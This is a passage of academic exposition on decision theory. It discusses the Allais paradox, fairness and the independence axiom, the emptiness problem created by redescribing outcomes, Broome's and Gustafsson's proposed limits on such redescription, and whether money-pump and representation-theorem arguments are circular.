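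These choices violate independence. In each case, the two options pay the same if the ball is numbered 12 or higher. If it is one of the other eleven balls, both cases offer a sure 100 million or a gamble with ten chances in eleven of 500 million. According to independence, someone who prefers the sure 100 million should take the first option in both cases, and someone who prefers the gamble should take the second.

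We can remove the violation by including disappointment in the outcomes. In the first choice, a person who takes the risky option and draws ball 11 wins nothing despite having had a 99 per cent chance of at least 100 million. In the second, a person who takes the risky option and draws the same ball had only a 10 per cent chance of winning. If "nothing, and bitterly disappointed" is a different outcome from "nothing, as expected", the first eleven balls no longer offer the same gamble in both choices, so independence does not require the person to choose the same way.

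Suppose 500 million has a utility of 12, 100 million has a utility of 10, and winning nothing has a utility of 0. In the second choice, the riskier option is better, with an expected utility of 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 against 0.11 × 10 = 1.1. Without disappointment, the risky option is also better in the first choice:

0.10 × 12 + 0.89 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 10.1,

compared with 10 for the safe option. If a disappointing zero has a utility of −20 instead of 0, the total falls to 9.9, and the person should take the safe option, as Allais recommended.

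With these numbers, this works only if the disappointment lowers the person's utility by more than 10 units, which is more than the difference between winning 100 million francs and winning nothing. Some people might be that disappointed, but this is a substantial claim about them, and we can't establish it just by showing that it makes their choices consistent.

Another version of the reply uses regret, which comes from comparing the result with what another choice would have brought. Baccelli and Mongin object that defenders usually add regret only where it helps. A person who takes the safe option and draws ball 5 may also regret missing 500 million. Once we include every regret, whether the theory permits Allais's choices depends on the relative strength of the regrets.

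Baccelli and Mongin also test the reply against existing formal theories of regret and disappointment, which derive the strength of these feelings from general rules. They conclude that such theories can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

Other philosophers are more sympathetic to redescription. Richard Bradley largely endorses it in a 2017 book, which Mongin and Baccelli (2020) discuss in *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes*. Wolfgang Schwarz would keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and constrain the utilities instead. He allows that it may sometimes be more convenient to define utility over material goods alone and change the rule, but he regards that as a different project that shares the name "decision theory".

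### A fair toss

Independence can also conflict with fairness. The economist Peter Diamond gave an example in 1967, which Mark Machina later turned into a story about a mother with one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than choose one herself. If the only outcomes are "Abigail gets the treat" and "Benjamin gets the treat", they have the same utility, and so does any gamble between them, so the toss can't be better than choosing a child directly. Bradley and Stefansson note that this preference for fairness violates a principle that decision theorists very widely endorse.

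The conflict disappears if we include how the mother decides in the description of each outcome. Suppose a child getting the treat has a utility of 10 if the mother simply chooses and 12 if the child wins a fair toss. The coin toss then has an expected utility of 12, because the utility is 12 whichever child wins.

The extra detail matters again after the toss. Suppose Abigail wins. Their mother can still either give Abigail the treat or toss the coin again, and Benjamin argues that she should toss again because she preferred a toss before. If she cares only about who gets the treat and the chances that remain, she will keep tossing the coin and never hand over the treat. But if she cares about deciding fairly, she has already decided fairly, and a second toss would be unfair to Abigail.

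Benjamin's argument assumes that a risk stops mattering once it has passed. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's objection that arguments of this kind assume the separability that people who depart from expected utility theory reject.

*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) connects this dispute to what people value. If the mother values a fair gamble for its own sake, losing something to have one doesn't show that she is irrational. If she values gambles only for their possible outcomes, it is harder to see why a toss should be better than either child getting the treat.

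As with transitivity, we can extend the method to cover any preferences between prospects. Suppose a person ranks a finite list of prospects in any order. We can label each outcome with the prospect it came from, so that "nothing, from the risky option in the first choice" is a different outcome from "nothing, from the riskier option in the second". We then give every outcome of a prospect the same utility, which is the prospect's position in the ranking, counting from the bottom. The prospect's expected utility equals that number too, so the expected utilities rank the prospects as the person did. If the person's preferences are circular, we can first remove the circle by labelling each prospect with the alternative it was offered against.

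The resulting utilities can be absurd. They imply that someone who takes the risky option in Allais's first choice doesn't care whether they then win 500 million or nothing. Other utilities with the same average would fit the choices just as well, but the choices alone give no reason to prefer them to the absurd ones.

The labels also make it impossible to offer some of the gambles that independence covers. For example, nobody can guarantee Abigail the outcome "Abigail wins a fair toss", because a toss she was certain to win wouldn't be fair.

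### The emptiness problem

The method goes back to 1955, when Davidson and colleagues answered the objection about changing tastes by counting x today and x tomorrow as different alternatives. Maurice's ranking distinguishes alternatives in the same way, but by what he rejected instead of by date. Davidson and colleagues added that the method would deal with many other apparent objections to transitivity, but they did not discuss whether it might deal with too many.

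Davidson and colleagues did not allow Mr. S. the same kind of distinction. They argued that his preferences make a rational choice impossible, because whichever of the three posts he takes, he prefers one of the others. But if outcomes can differ by date, they can also differ by which post was rejected. The formal theory allows Mr. S. to treat "the full professorship instead of the associate post" and "the full professorship instead of the assistant post" as different outcomes. To reach their conclusion, Davidson and colleagues therefore needed a further assumption about what he cared about.

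In 1968, Howard Raiffa described a reply to Allais like the one about disappointment, and complained that under it "no longer is zero the same as zero". The psychologist Amos Tversky made the point more generally in 1975. Without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, he wrote, "the theory becomes empty from both descriptive and normative standpoints". It would fit anything people did and give nobody a reason to choose differently.

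The economist Paul Anand showed in 1990 that any intransitive behaviour can be redescribed as transitive, and any transitive behaviour as intransitive. For example, someone might prefer hot coffee to tea, tea to water, and water to cold coffee. These preferences are transitive, but they become circular if we call both kinds of coffee "coffee". Anand argued that we need to agree on what counts as an option before we can test whether someone's choices are consistent. In *The Philosophy of Intransitive Preference* (1993), he rejected the claim that rationality requires transitive preferences.

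Broome's name for the difficulty is the emptiness problem. It has two steps:

1. For any pattern of choices, there is some description of the outcomes on which those choices satisfy the axioms.
2. If every description is acceptable, no pattern of choices violates the axioms.

The constructions above establish the first step for choices between pairs of options and between finitely many prospects. The second step follows from the first, but only if every description is acceptable. Anyone who wants to keep the axioms as a test of rationality must therefore reject some descriptions and explain why they reject Herb's but not Maurice's.

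The problem is especially serious for people who think that rationality requires only consistency. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome calls them moderate Humeans, after the philosopher David Hume. They hold that no single preference is irrational, however strange, but that some combinations are. If redescription can make any combination of choices consistent, they have no grounds for criticising any choices. Broome concludes that they must either allow any pattern of preferences, or accept that some preferences are irrational in themselves and give up the Humean view.

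Logic faces a similar difficulty, but nobody thinks it is empty. "The bank is open" and "the bank is not open" can both be true if the first sentence is about a business and the second is about the side of a river. We can usually find out whether a speaker meant the same thing by "bank" both times, and if they did, they have contradicted themselves. In the same way, Maurice can tell us whether he sees staying at home as two outcomes. Baccelli and Mongin think that asking people can work in simple cases like the polite guest's. But someone facing Allais's choices may not know whether they regard winning nothing as one outcome or two, and may not even understand the question.

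## Proposed limits on how outcomes may be described

Maurice can say that he counts staying at home as two outcomes, but Herb can say the same about a Fiat share. If we accept whatever people say, we have to accept both claims. To criticise Herb, we need a rule about which distinctions count. But such a rule seems to restrict what people may want, and many philosophers deny that wanting something can be irrational in itself.

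### Broome's argument against moderate Humeans

Hume held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest discomfort. He thought a desire was open to criticism only if it rested on a false belief, and that even then the fault lay in the belief.

In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome calls someone who stops there an extreme Humean. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational, but accepts two kinds of constraint on combinations of preferences:

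- **Means and ends:** if two actions matter to a person only for their results, they should not prefer the action whose result they like less.
- **Consistency:** preferences should obey transitivity and the other axioms of decision theory.

For example, someone who cares about two trains only for their arrival times, and wants to arrive early, should not prefer the later train. Broome (1999), in *Ethics out of Economics*, describes his target as the idea that reason can tell us which means suit our ends but can't assess the ends themselves. Mamou reconstructs his argument against it in seven steps:

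1. Rational preferences are transitive.
2. Maurice's preferences between home, Rome and mountaineering run in a circle, yet they seem rational.
3. If staying at home counts as two outcomes, his preferences are transitive after all.
4. If every such redescription is acceptable, transitivity is an empty requirement.
5. To prevent this, we must either refuse to count some outcomes as different or require people to be indifferent between them.
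6. A moderate Humean can do neither.
7. So moderate Humeanism collapses into extreme Humeanism.

Most of the dispute is about step 6. Requiring Maurice to be indifferent between staying at home when he could have visited Rome and staying at home when he could have gone climbing directly forbids him to prefer one to the other, however well that preference fits with his others. Counting them as the same outcome has the same effect, because nobody can prefer an outcome to itself.

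Even with unlimited redescription, transitivity restricts how Maurice ranks outcomes that nobody could offer him together. Broome calls a preference practical if the person could face a choice between the two options, and he concludes that a moderate Humean must allow any pattern of practical preferences.

### Differences that justify a preference

Broome himself gives up the Humean view. Under his 1991 rule, two outcomes count as different if and only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one of them. He calls such a difference a justifier. He also states the rule as a requirement of indifference, under which a person must be indifferent between two outcomes if and only if no justifier separates them.

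Suppose that nothing justifies preferring a Fiat share offered alongside Renault to a Fiat share offered alongside Volkswagen. If we count them as one outcome, Herb's preferences run in a circle. If we count them as two but require indifference between them, his preferences violate either that requirement or transitivity. He prefers Fiat to Renault when offered those two, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat when offered those two, so by transitivity he must prefer the Fiat share offered alongside Renault to the one offered alongside Volkswagen.

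Filipović explains that a justifier, for Broome, is something that changes how good an outcome is. If it really is cowardly for Maurice to stay at home when he could be in the mountains, doing so is worse than staying at home instead of visiting Rome, and he may treat the two as different outcomes. If it isn't cowardly, and nothing else separates them, he is in the same position as Herb.

This standard does not depend on what people happen to prefer. Broome says he prefers brushing his teeth thoroughly to brushing them quickly, although his dentist has hinted that thorough brushing wears them out. If the dentist is right, Broome prefers what is worse for him. Likewise, a difference between outcomes can affect what Maurice wants without affecting how good the outcomes are.

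It is often hard to say which differences make an outcome better or worse. Filipović, following a point that José Luis Bermúdez made in 2009, changes Maurice's reason for choosing mountaineering over home. Maurice now expects that if he stays home he will watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to visit them. He wouldn't watch anything about Rome, so the feeling arises only when the alternative is mountaineering. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, we need to know whether it is reasonable for Maurice to care about what he turned down, which is what the rule was supposed to tell us.

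In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome uses "good for" a person broadly enough to include mere fun, so it would be odd for him not to count Maurice's unpleasant feeling. But Herb's hatred of buying a Fiat when he could have bought a Volkswagen is unpleasant too. Filipović argues that Broome would need a list of rationally permissible feelings to accept one and reject the other. If Maurice's feeling doesn't count, however, he has to ignore something that matters to him, and he may reasonably ask what he gains by doing so.

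Broome could answer that the transitivity of "better than" is a truth of logic, so Maurice is no freer to reject it than to contradict himself. Filipović doubts that transitivity is as secure as the law against contradictions, and adds that laws of logic usually govern what to believe, not what to choose. A complete theory of what is good for people might settle all these cases. Until we have one, we can apply the rule confidently only to cases where we already agree about the answer.

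### Required indifference

Gustafsson changes Broome's rule slightly because it gives the wrong result for some preferential gaps. In his version, we should treat two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires us to be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

| Attitudes that rationality permits | Broome's rule | Gustafsson's rule |
|---|---|---|
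| A preference for one outcome | Different | Different |
| Only indifference | Same | Same |
| Only a preferential gap | Same | Different |

The choice between caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country is a famous example from Jean-Paul Sartre. If these options are so unlike each other that it would be irrational to rank them at all, Broome's rule absurdly implies that they are the same outcome. Gustafsson later argues that preferential gaps are irrational. If he is right, rationality never requires a gap and the two rules agree, but he needs a rule that works before he has made that argument.

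Gustafsson's rule has its own difficulty with similar outcomes. If a coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, rationality arguably requires indifference in both cases. The rule would then make one lump the same outcome as two, and two the same as three, which implies that one is the same as three. But the drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and may have a preference between them, so the rule would also make them different outcomes.

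Gustafsson replies that people can tell one lump from two indirectly. A cup with one lump tastes noticeably different from a cup with three, while a cup with two doesn't, and this is a difference between them. The reply works only if a person may care how a cup compares with another that nobody has offered them. That is a little surprising in a rule meant to stop people from caring about mere comparisons, although a cup of coffee, unlike Herb's Fiat share, keeps this property whatever else is on offer.

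The rule also helps Gustafsson with a problem about money pumps. Suppose Maurice prefers home-instead-of-Rome to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to home-instead-of-Rome. These preferences are cyclic even after redescription, but no trader can exploit them, because nobody can offer him a choice between home-instead-of-Rome and mountaineering.

Gustafsson argues that Maurice may care about being a coward but not about what the alternative was. Maurice must then be indifferent between "home instead of Rome" and "home without being a coward", so they are one outcome under the rule. A trader can offer him a choice between mountaineering and staying home without being a coward, for instance if he climbed the same mountain last week and has nothing left to prove. This makes a money pump for these preferences possible.

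The same reasoning counts against Herb if he cares only about which share he turned down. But if he cares about the hatred he feels, as Maurice cares about cowardice, Gustafsson has to say that it is irrational to care about that feeling. Neither his rule nor Broome's settles whether it is.

### Lost opportunities and old plans

Gustafsson answers the question directly in two cases that matter to money pumps, one of which concerns people who want to avoid being pumped. At the last offer in the simplest money pump, Mr. S. holds the associate post (B) and can pay to get back the full professorship he started with (A), leaving him with A⁻. He prefers A⁻ to B, but he might prefer keeping B to "A⁻, having been pumped". If so, he can refuse the last trade.

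Gustafsson holds that this preference is irrational. When Mr. S. faces the last offer, he has already lost the chance to keep A for free, and choosing B won't recover it. The loss is a sunk cost, and the usual advice is to ignore sunk costs. Someone who sits through a bad film because the ticket was expensive doesn't get the money back by staying. On Gustafsson's view, Mr. S. must therefore be indifferent between A⁻ and "A⁻ when I could have kept A". By Gustafsson's rule they are the same outcome, so Mr. S. can't escape by distinguishing them.

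The comparison with the film is imperfect because Mr. S. need not make any mistake like that of a filmgoer who thinks staying will make the ticket better value. He can't recover the chance to keep A for free, but his last choice does decide whether he ends up having paid for a post he already had. If he dislikes that for its own sake, he can avoid it. To call his dislike irrational, we must also claim that this fact about his past is not worth caring about.

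Other facts about lost chances do seem worth caring about. When Abigail wins the toss for the treat, Benjamin's chance of winning is also gone, but a parent can reasonably care that he had one. Gustafsson could reply that the parent cares about fairness, which is a good reason, just as cowardice is a good reason for Maurice. That is fair, but it distinguishes the cases by what is valuable rather than by whether the opportunity has passed.

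The other case concerns people who want to keep to a plan. Suppose Mr. S. plans to refuse every offer in the Upfront Money Pump and reaches the last one, where he can keep A or take C. He prefers C to A, but he might prefer "A, as planned" to "C, having abandoned the plan". Gustafsson argues that having made a decision is not in itself a reason to keep to it. The reasons for making the plan no longer apply. Even when Mr. S. made the plan, he would have preferred to take C at this point, if the plan itself were set aside.

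This is more persuasive than the argument about sunk costs. People often have good reasons to keep to a plan, because they have promised to do so or because others rely on them, but these reasons go beyond the mere fact that they decided. Still, taking pride in finishing what one starts is a recognisable human motive, and a moderate Humean has no grounds for calling it irrational. Gustafsson admits that such restrictions depart from a purely formal decision theory, and cites Broome's argument that decision theory needs some restrictions.

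### Preferences about impossible choices

Dreier (1996), in *Rational preference*, finds the Humean view very attractive and tries to save it without forbidding any individual preference. He accepts that Maurice may count staying at home as two outcomes, provided that the rest of Maurice's preferences support the distinction. We test whether they do by asking Maurice about choices he could never face.

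Maurice would rather stay home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. Transitivity therefore requires him to prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. He can't choose between these, because if mountaineering is on offer, Rome is not the alternative to home. But he can imagine staying home without being a coward, and ask whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. He passes the test if he would, and otherwise his preferences really are intransitive. He also fails if he hadn't noticed the circle, or had noticed it and doesn't care what he turns down.

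These are strange preferences if we define a preference, as Broome does in *Ethics out of Economics*, by what a person would choose if they had the choice. Dreier has to treat them as attitudes that people can discover by using their imagination. But decision theory already makes similar demands. As Filipović points out, Savage's theory includes acts that lead to the same outcome in every state, and these are rarely available in practice. In the omelet example, one such act would produce a six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg were rotten.

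Mamou objects that a person can fail the test and still have reasonable preferences. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She chooses mountaineering over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over mountaineering because she loves the city. But she chooses home over Rome because visiting Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, and she is very sensitive to the historical rivalry between Italy and her own country. As far as we know, she would rather ski than stay at home, even if staying at home meant turning down Rome, so she fails the test that Maurice passes.

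Dreier could reply that we have asked Mauricette the wrong question. For her, Rome is the option that changes with the alternative, so we should divide Rome into two outcomes and leave home as one. Her ranking, from best to worst, is then Rome instead of mountaineering, mountaineering, home, and Rome instead of home. We would now ask whether she would prefer Rome without the homesickness to staying at home, and she probably would. But we had to know her reasons already to choose the right question.

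Mamou's other character, Alanis, is like Mauricette except that she does prefer staying home, when the alternative is Rome, to mountaineering. She loves skiing, but not as much as the relief of avoiding homesickness in Rome. She passes the original test, but Mamou argues that this isn't enough to make her preferences rational, because her circle comes from the relation between Rome and home, not from anything special about mountaineering. This example is less convincing, because if she feels relieved at home only when she has escaped Rome, she has reason to treat home with relief and home without it as different outcomes.

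Mamou considers a stricter test that covers every imaginary comparison, not just one. It would heavily burden people with many options. If we distinguish each option by its alternative, five options give 20 outcomes, which form 190 pairs. Only ten of these pairs are possible choices, so a person would need consistent attitudes to the other 180. Mamou doubts that anyone should have to consider such comparisons before settling how to describe their options.

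Filipović objects that Herb passes Dreier's test. Herb likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he plausibly prefers that outcome both to Volkswagen and to Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. These attitudes fit his ranking but leave his actual choices circular, and we could add suitable attitudes to any other circle. The test can therefore detect someone who lacks the attitudes that would make their choices consistent, but it can't show that anyone's choices are irrational whatever their attitudes.

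### Properties instead of outcomes

In 1991, the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that people want options because of their properties. Suppose John wants to go to the cinema because it would be entertaining, but is reluctant because his mother hoped to spend the evening with him and will be disappointed. A theory that records only his attitude to going out leaves out the properties that attract him and put him off.

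According to Mamou, Pettit concludes that decision theory can't stand by itself, because it starts from people's attitudes to outcomes but has no account of when two outcomes are the same. Pettit would decide this by the properties that people desire, and identify those properties through folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

This fits Maurice well, because he cares that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when the alternative is Rome. But "bought when Volkswagen was available" is also a property of a Fiat share, and if Herb dislikes that property for its own sake, we should divide his outcomes too. Everyday psychology might make us doubt that anyone has such a dislike, but it can't show that the dislike would be irrational.

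Mamou thinks Pettit gives too little support for relying on folk psychology. Filipović sets the proposal aside because Pettit himself accepts that decision theory, on his account, is neither independent nor practical, so the account is of little use to someone who wants a theory of how to choose. It may be more useful for explaining Maurice's choices than for judging them.

### Everything relevant to the agent

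Mamou rejects step 6 of Broome's argument. He holds that when decision theorists describe a choice, they assume the description includes everything relevant to the agent. For instance, a textbook might describe bets on the colour of a ball by listing only the payoffs, on the assumption that the agent does not care about the colour itself. If the agent enjoyed seeing a red ball, the description would be incomplete and the theory would not yet apply.

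Maurice therefore has to decide what he cares about before anyone can assess him. If he cares only about the destination, there are three outcomes and his preferences are irrational, but if he also cares about cowardice, there are four and his preferences are fine. He can't claim that both descriptions are complete. Decision theory doesn't determine which is correct. According to Mamou, moderate Humeanism doesn't either, because it is a view about preferences between outcomes already described. It neither permits nor forbids limits on how they are described, so it doesn't collapse.

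Mamou would leave the description of outcomes to a separate theory of representation. His example is an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman about a disease expected to kill 600 people. People usually preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but they also usually preferred a one-in-three chance that nobody would die to the certainty that 400 would die. These answers are inconsistent only if "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are the same outcome to the person answering. Mamou wants to settle that before judging the choice, since otherwise we can't tell whether the decision was bad or the outcomes were badly described.

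One might hope to avoid the problem with Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which allows us to describe an option in more or less detail without changing its value. The value of staying at home is an average of its more specific versions:

V(home) = V(home, not a coward) × P(not a coward | home) + V(home, a coward) × P(a coward | home).

Suppose Maurice values staying at home at 10 if it isn't cowardly and 2 if it is, Rome at 8, and mountaineering at 5. If he thinks the two versions of home are equally likely, home has an expected value of 6. This gives the transitive ranking Rome, home, mountaineering. But two of his three choices contradict it, since he stays at home when the alternative is Rome and goes mountaineering when the alternative is home.

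Mamou points out that Maurice can still say he wasn't evaluating "home" in general. When the alternative is Rome, he knows staying home won't be cowardly, and he gives it a value of 10. Jeffrey's theory makes different descriptions of a single option agree with each other, but we still have to find out which option Maurice had in mind.

Mamou's recommended separation makes it clearer what people disagree about, but it doesn't rule out Herb's preferences. Herb knows how he feels, and whether Volkswagen is available is highly relevant to him. If relevance to the agent is the only test, he may describe his choice as having four outcomes, which makes his preferences transitive. Filipović argues that the separate theory of representation can't repair this, because it must either follow the agent's interests and allow Herb's description, or override them and so replace Mamou's assumption instead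 of supporting it. Mamou allows that an argument against Humeans might succeed at this earlier stage.

### Giving up transitivity as a universal rule

Filipović would not divide outcomes in this way at all. He identifies outcomes with things that a person can choose, exchange and end up with, regardless of the alternatives. Maurice then has only three outcomes, and his thoughts about cowardice are reasons for ranking them, not parts of them. Outcomes can still include some facts about the past. For example, a stolen $100 is different from a gift of $100, because a person can have either one regardless of what else was on offer.

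With outcomes like these, Maurice's preferences are circular. Filipović accepts this but denies that it makes them irrational. He thinks transitivity is a sound requirement for only some kinds of choice. It can fail when people compare options in two or more respects, such as boredom and cowardice, and some of those respects matter only for certain pairs of options.

Maurice still needs a way to choose. Filipović suggests what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. If Maurice finds all three options acceptable, he takes whichever comes first, so he never cycles among them. Filipović also draws on the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who judges rules for choosing by how well they work in a particular environment, including how accurate they are and how little information they need.

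This policy avoids trouble partly by ignoring the preferences it was meant to defend. If someone offers Maurice a day at home and then a day in the mountains, he stays at home, even though he would rather climb and thinks staying is cowardly. A satisficer with perfectly transitive preferences could make similar choices. Filipović sketches the suggestion briefly and leaves open which rules suit which situations.

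Under Gigerenzer's approach, we would judge Herb by his results, without any rule about how to divide outcomes. His stated aim is a higher return, so we could compare his way of choosing shares with others and see which earns more. This works only because his aim is clear and measurable. Nobody has an equally clear way to measure whether Maurice's choices go well.

One could also keep expected utility theory and replace transitivity with a weaker axiom. Filipović rejects this because redescription causes the same trouble for independence and continuity. We would have to weaken those axioms too, and the resulting theory would have very little content.

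### The agent's interests or an outside standard

Filipović argues that any limit on redescription permits too much if the agent's own interests set it, and otherwise needs a further theory of value to justify it.

A limit based on the agent's interests uses those interests both to decide which outcomes count as different and to rank them. Someone who ranks one option in two different places usually has a reason, and that reason also allows them to count the option as two outcomes, so the inconsistency disappears.

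We might try to prevent this by ignoring any feature of an option that is only a fact about what the alternatives are. Filipović responds with a new version of Herb, who expects Italian cars to do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany in the Second World War. Being Italian is an ordinary feature of a Fiat, but it affects Herb's choice only when the alternative is a Volkswagen. The rule would therefore still let him treat getting a Fiat as two different outcomes for this foolish reason.

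Moderate Humeans can partly answer this with their requirement about means and ends. If Herb wants only a higher return from his shares, and expects each share's return to be the same whatever else is available, he should rank the shares by expected return. Such a ranking can't be cyclic, so his preferences are irrational by the standard of his own aim. But if he also wants to avoid certain pairings for their own sake, this argument no longer applies, and moderate Humeans must accept his preferences as they accept other strange desires.

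An outside standard can reject Herb in both cases, as Broome and Gustafsson want. But it needs a theory of which reasons are good, because we can't show from consistency alone that cowardice is a good reason to divide an outcome and that hatred of a pairing is a bad one. Filipović adds that the answers will often depend on context, since whether it is cowardly for Maurice to stay at home depends partly on what people around him regard as cowardly. Two people could then have the same preferences for the same reasons, yet only one would be rational.

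The requirement of transitivity also becomes harder to justify, because it seems less obvious that preferences should be transitive when outcomes are described in a way that leaves out something the person cares about. If the correct description excludes Maurice's feeling of silliness, he can satisfy the requirement only by ignoring that feeling, and he will sometimes end up with an option he likes less.

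## Whether the arguments are circular

Defenders of transitivity can reply to Filipović that people with circular preferences can end up paying for nothing, which looks bad for them whatever they value. This reply seems to need no theory of value, but it is weak if the money pump argument assumes what it is supposed to prove.

People who call arguments for coherence circular can mean any of four things:

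- The conclusion is already among the premises.
- The argument needs a list of outcomes and can't supply one.
- The requirement is empty, because some description of the outcomes satisfies it whatever a person does.
- "Loss" has no meaning for someone whose preferences conflict.

These complaints are easy to confuse. An engineer who calculates that a bridge will hold has to find out separately how heavy the lorries are, but the calculation doesn't assume that the bridge will hold.

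### Whether the money pump assumes transitivity

The charge of begging the question runs as follows:

1. The money pump is meant to show that circular preferences are irrational.
2. One of its premises is that rational preferences are transitive.
3. Anyone who thinks circular preferences can be rational will reject that premise.
4. So the money pump can't persuade anyone who needs persuading.

Premise 2 is false. In the Upfront Money Pump, where the offers stop as soon as Mr. S. accepts one, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use only four comparisons between the full professorship (A), the same post with $20 less (A⁻), the associate post (B) and the assistant post (C):

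| Preference | Where it matters | Why he has it |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | Third offer | Part of his circle |
| B over C | Second offer | Part of his circle |
| A⁻ over B | First offer | He prefers A to B by more than $20 |
| A over A⁻ | The verdict that he has lost | He would rather have the money |

None of these preferences is derived from two others. Mr. S. has all four, and they form a cycle, so they can't depend on a hidden assumption that preferences are transitive.

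In the simplest money pump, Mr. S. needs a step of this kind to escape. He refuses B at the second offer because he prefers C to A⁻. Gustafsson infers that preference from Mr. S.'s preference for C over A, using a limited form of transitivity.

Filipović is suspicious of the premise that some payment is too small to reverse a preference. He thinks it implies continuity, which few people would accept unless they already wanted preferences to be transitive and complete. Gustafsson distinguishes the premise from the continuity axiom, which concerns small probabilities rather than small payments. In any case, Mr. S. can accept the premise and keep his cyclic preferences, because he only has to be willing to pay something for a post he prefers.

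The circularity objection is stronger against attempts to extend the money-pump argument beyond cycles of strict preference, because using small payments to break ties assumes a special case of transitivity.

### Returning to the same outcome

Comparing A with A⁻ raises a harder question because it treats A⁻ as the same post with less money. That might seem to rule out caring about how one came to hold the post.

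*On Money-Pump Arguments* describes someone who repeatedly pays to move between cities. If this person cares about journeys and not locations, each payment buys something new, even though an observer might conclude after the thousandth move that the person's preferences are circular. A contributor to the discussion *a confusion about preference orderings* likewise points out that money pumps work only if preferences are coarse-grained enough for people to trade one state of affairs for another.

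This reply is harder to make against the Upfront Money Pump, because Mr. S. pays at the first offer and makes no other trades. The only part of his history he could care about is that he could have kept A for free. If he cares more generally about which posts he turned down, his preferences may not be circular. But he might object only to paying for a post he could have kept for free. He would then refuse the first offer, take B at the second and still have circular preferences.

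To rule out this escape, Gustafsson relies on his claim that it is irrational to care about sunk costs. This claim doesn't itself require preferences to be transitive, since a person can ignore sunk costs and still have circular preferences. But it is a claim about what is worth caring about, so the argument no longer rests on consistency alone.

### Weatherson's charge against representation theorems

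Maher objected that some Dutch book arguments beg the question, and recommended deriving the probability axioms from axioms of preference instead. Such derivations use representation theorems, which show that an expected-utility calculation can represent the preferences of anyone who satisfies those axioms. Weatherson (1999), in *Begging the Question and Bayesians*, replied that Maher's derivation begs the question against the same opponents.

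These opponents follow Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer, whose theory allows a person with little evidence to have a low credence in both a proposition and its negation. Suppose an urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are yellow and the other 60 are red or black in an unknown proportion. On the Dempster–Shafer theory, a person can give a weight of 1/3 to yellow and 2/3 to "red or black", without dividing the 2/3 between the two colours. Their credences in red and in black are then both 0, although their credence in "red or black" is 2/3. If they value a £1 bet at their credence that it will win, they get these values:

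| The bet pays £1 if the ball is | Value |
|---|---|
| Red | £0 |
| Yellow | £1/3 |
| Red or black | £2/3 |
| Yellow or black | £1/3 |

This person prefers the bet on yellow to the bet on red, but prefers a bet on red or black to a bet on yellow or black. That breaks the independence axiom, because the only difference between the two pairs is that both bets in the second also pay £1 if the ball is black.

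Maher defends independence by presenting each choice in stages. A ball is drawn, and if it is black, the person gets a fixed prize. If it isn't, they get a bet on red or a bet on yellow, and must say in advance which they want. The fixed prize is nothing in one version and £1 in the other, but the decision is the same in both. Weatherson agrees that it would be irrational to decide differently in the two versions.

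Weatherson objects to the next step, where Maher assumes that a bet in stages is worth the same as a single bet with the same payoffs. The person values a single bet on "red or black" using their credence in "red or black", which is 2/3. They value the version in stages using their separate credences in black and in red, which are both 0. The two valuations agree only if the credence in "red or black" depends on the two separate credences in some fixed way. He argues that this fixed rule would have to be addition, since almost everyone adds the credences in ordinary lotteries, and additivity is what Maher set out to prove.

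Whether an argument begs the question depends partly on its audience. Weatherson allows that Maher could treat the equivalence as obvious. The argument might then show undecided people that they were already committed to additivity, but it wouldn't persuade a follower of Dempster and Shafer.

The money pump against circular preferences avoids this objection because it involves no uncertainty. The money pump for independence is still open to it, because it treats refusing the travel agent's first offer, with the intention of accepting Paris later, as the same prospect as a single coin toss between Paris and home. Someone who values a prospect differently when it involves choices in stages can reject that step.

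### A money pump against transitive preferences

The complaint that the argument needs an outside input is correct as far as it goes:

1. Whether Mr. S. has lost anything depends on which outcomes he treats as the same.
2. Nothing in the money pump tells us which outcomes he treats as the same.
3. So the money pump can't show by itself that he is irrational.

This does no harm if we can get the information elsewhere. We know that Mr. S. cares about rank and salary because Davidson and colleagues invented him that way, and we could ask a real candidate what they care about. The emptiness problem makes the complaint more serious, because we have to forbid some descriptions of outcomes to keep transitivity from being empty, and consistency alone gives us no reason to forbid any.

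Filipović argues that money pumps can't provide the missing reason, because a trader can take money from Maurice as well as from Herb, who chooses shares by what else is on offer. If a trader could take money only from Herb, we could use exploitability to tell bad descriptions from good ones.

Maurice ranks staying at home without being a coward first, then Rome, then mountaineering, then staying at home as a coward. This ranking is transitive. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering trip and will pay a small amount, say £1, to switch to anything he prefers.

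| Maurice has | The trader offers, for £1 | Why he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Mountaineering | Rome | Climbing frightens him |
| Rome | Staying at home | Cities bore him, and no mountains are on offer |
| Staying at home | Mountaineering | It would now be cowardly to stay at home |

He ends up with the trip he started with and £3 less, and the trader can begin again.

Broome had considered this scheme in 1993 and thought it unfair. Maurice pays for a day at home that doesn't make him a coward, and the trader takes that away by offering him the mountains again, since staying at home would now be cowardly. Broome compares this to stealing a man's shirt and selling it back to him. Being rational can't protect anyone from that, so Maurice's loss is no evidence that he is irrational.

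Filipović answers that the trader doesn't cheat, because he has no information that Maurice lacks and only makes offers that Maurice is free to refuse. Filipović argues that if money pumps show that the axioms have practical value, obeying the axioms ought to protect people from this kind of trading.

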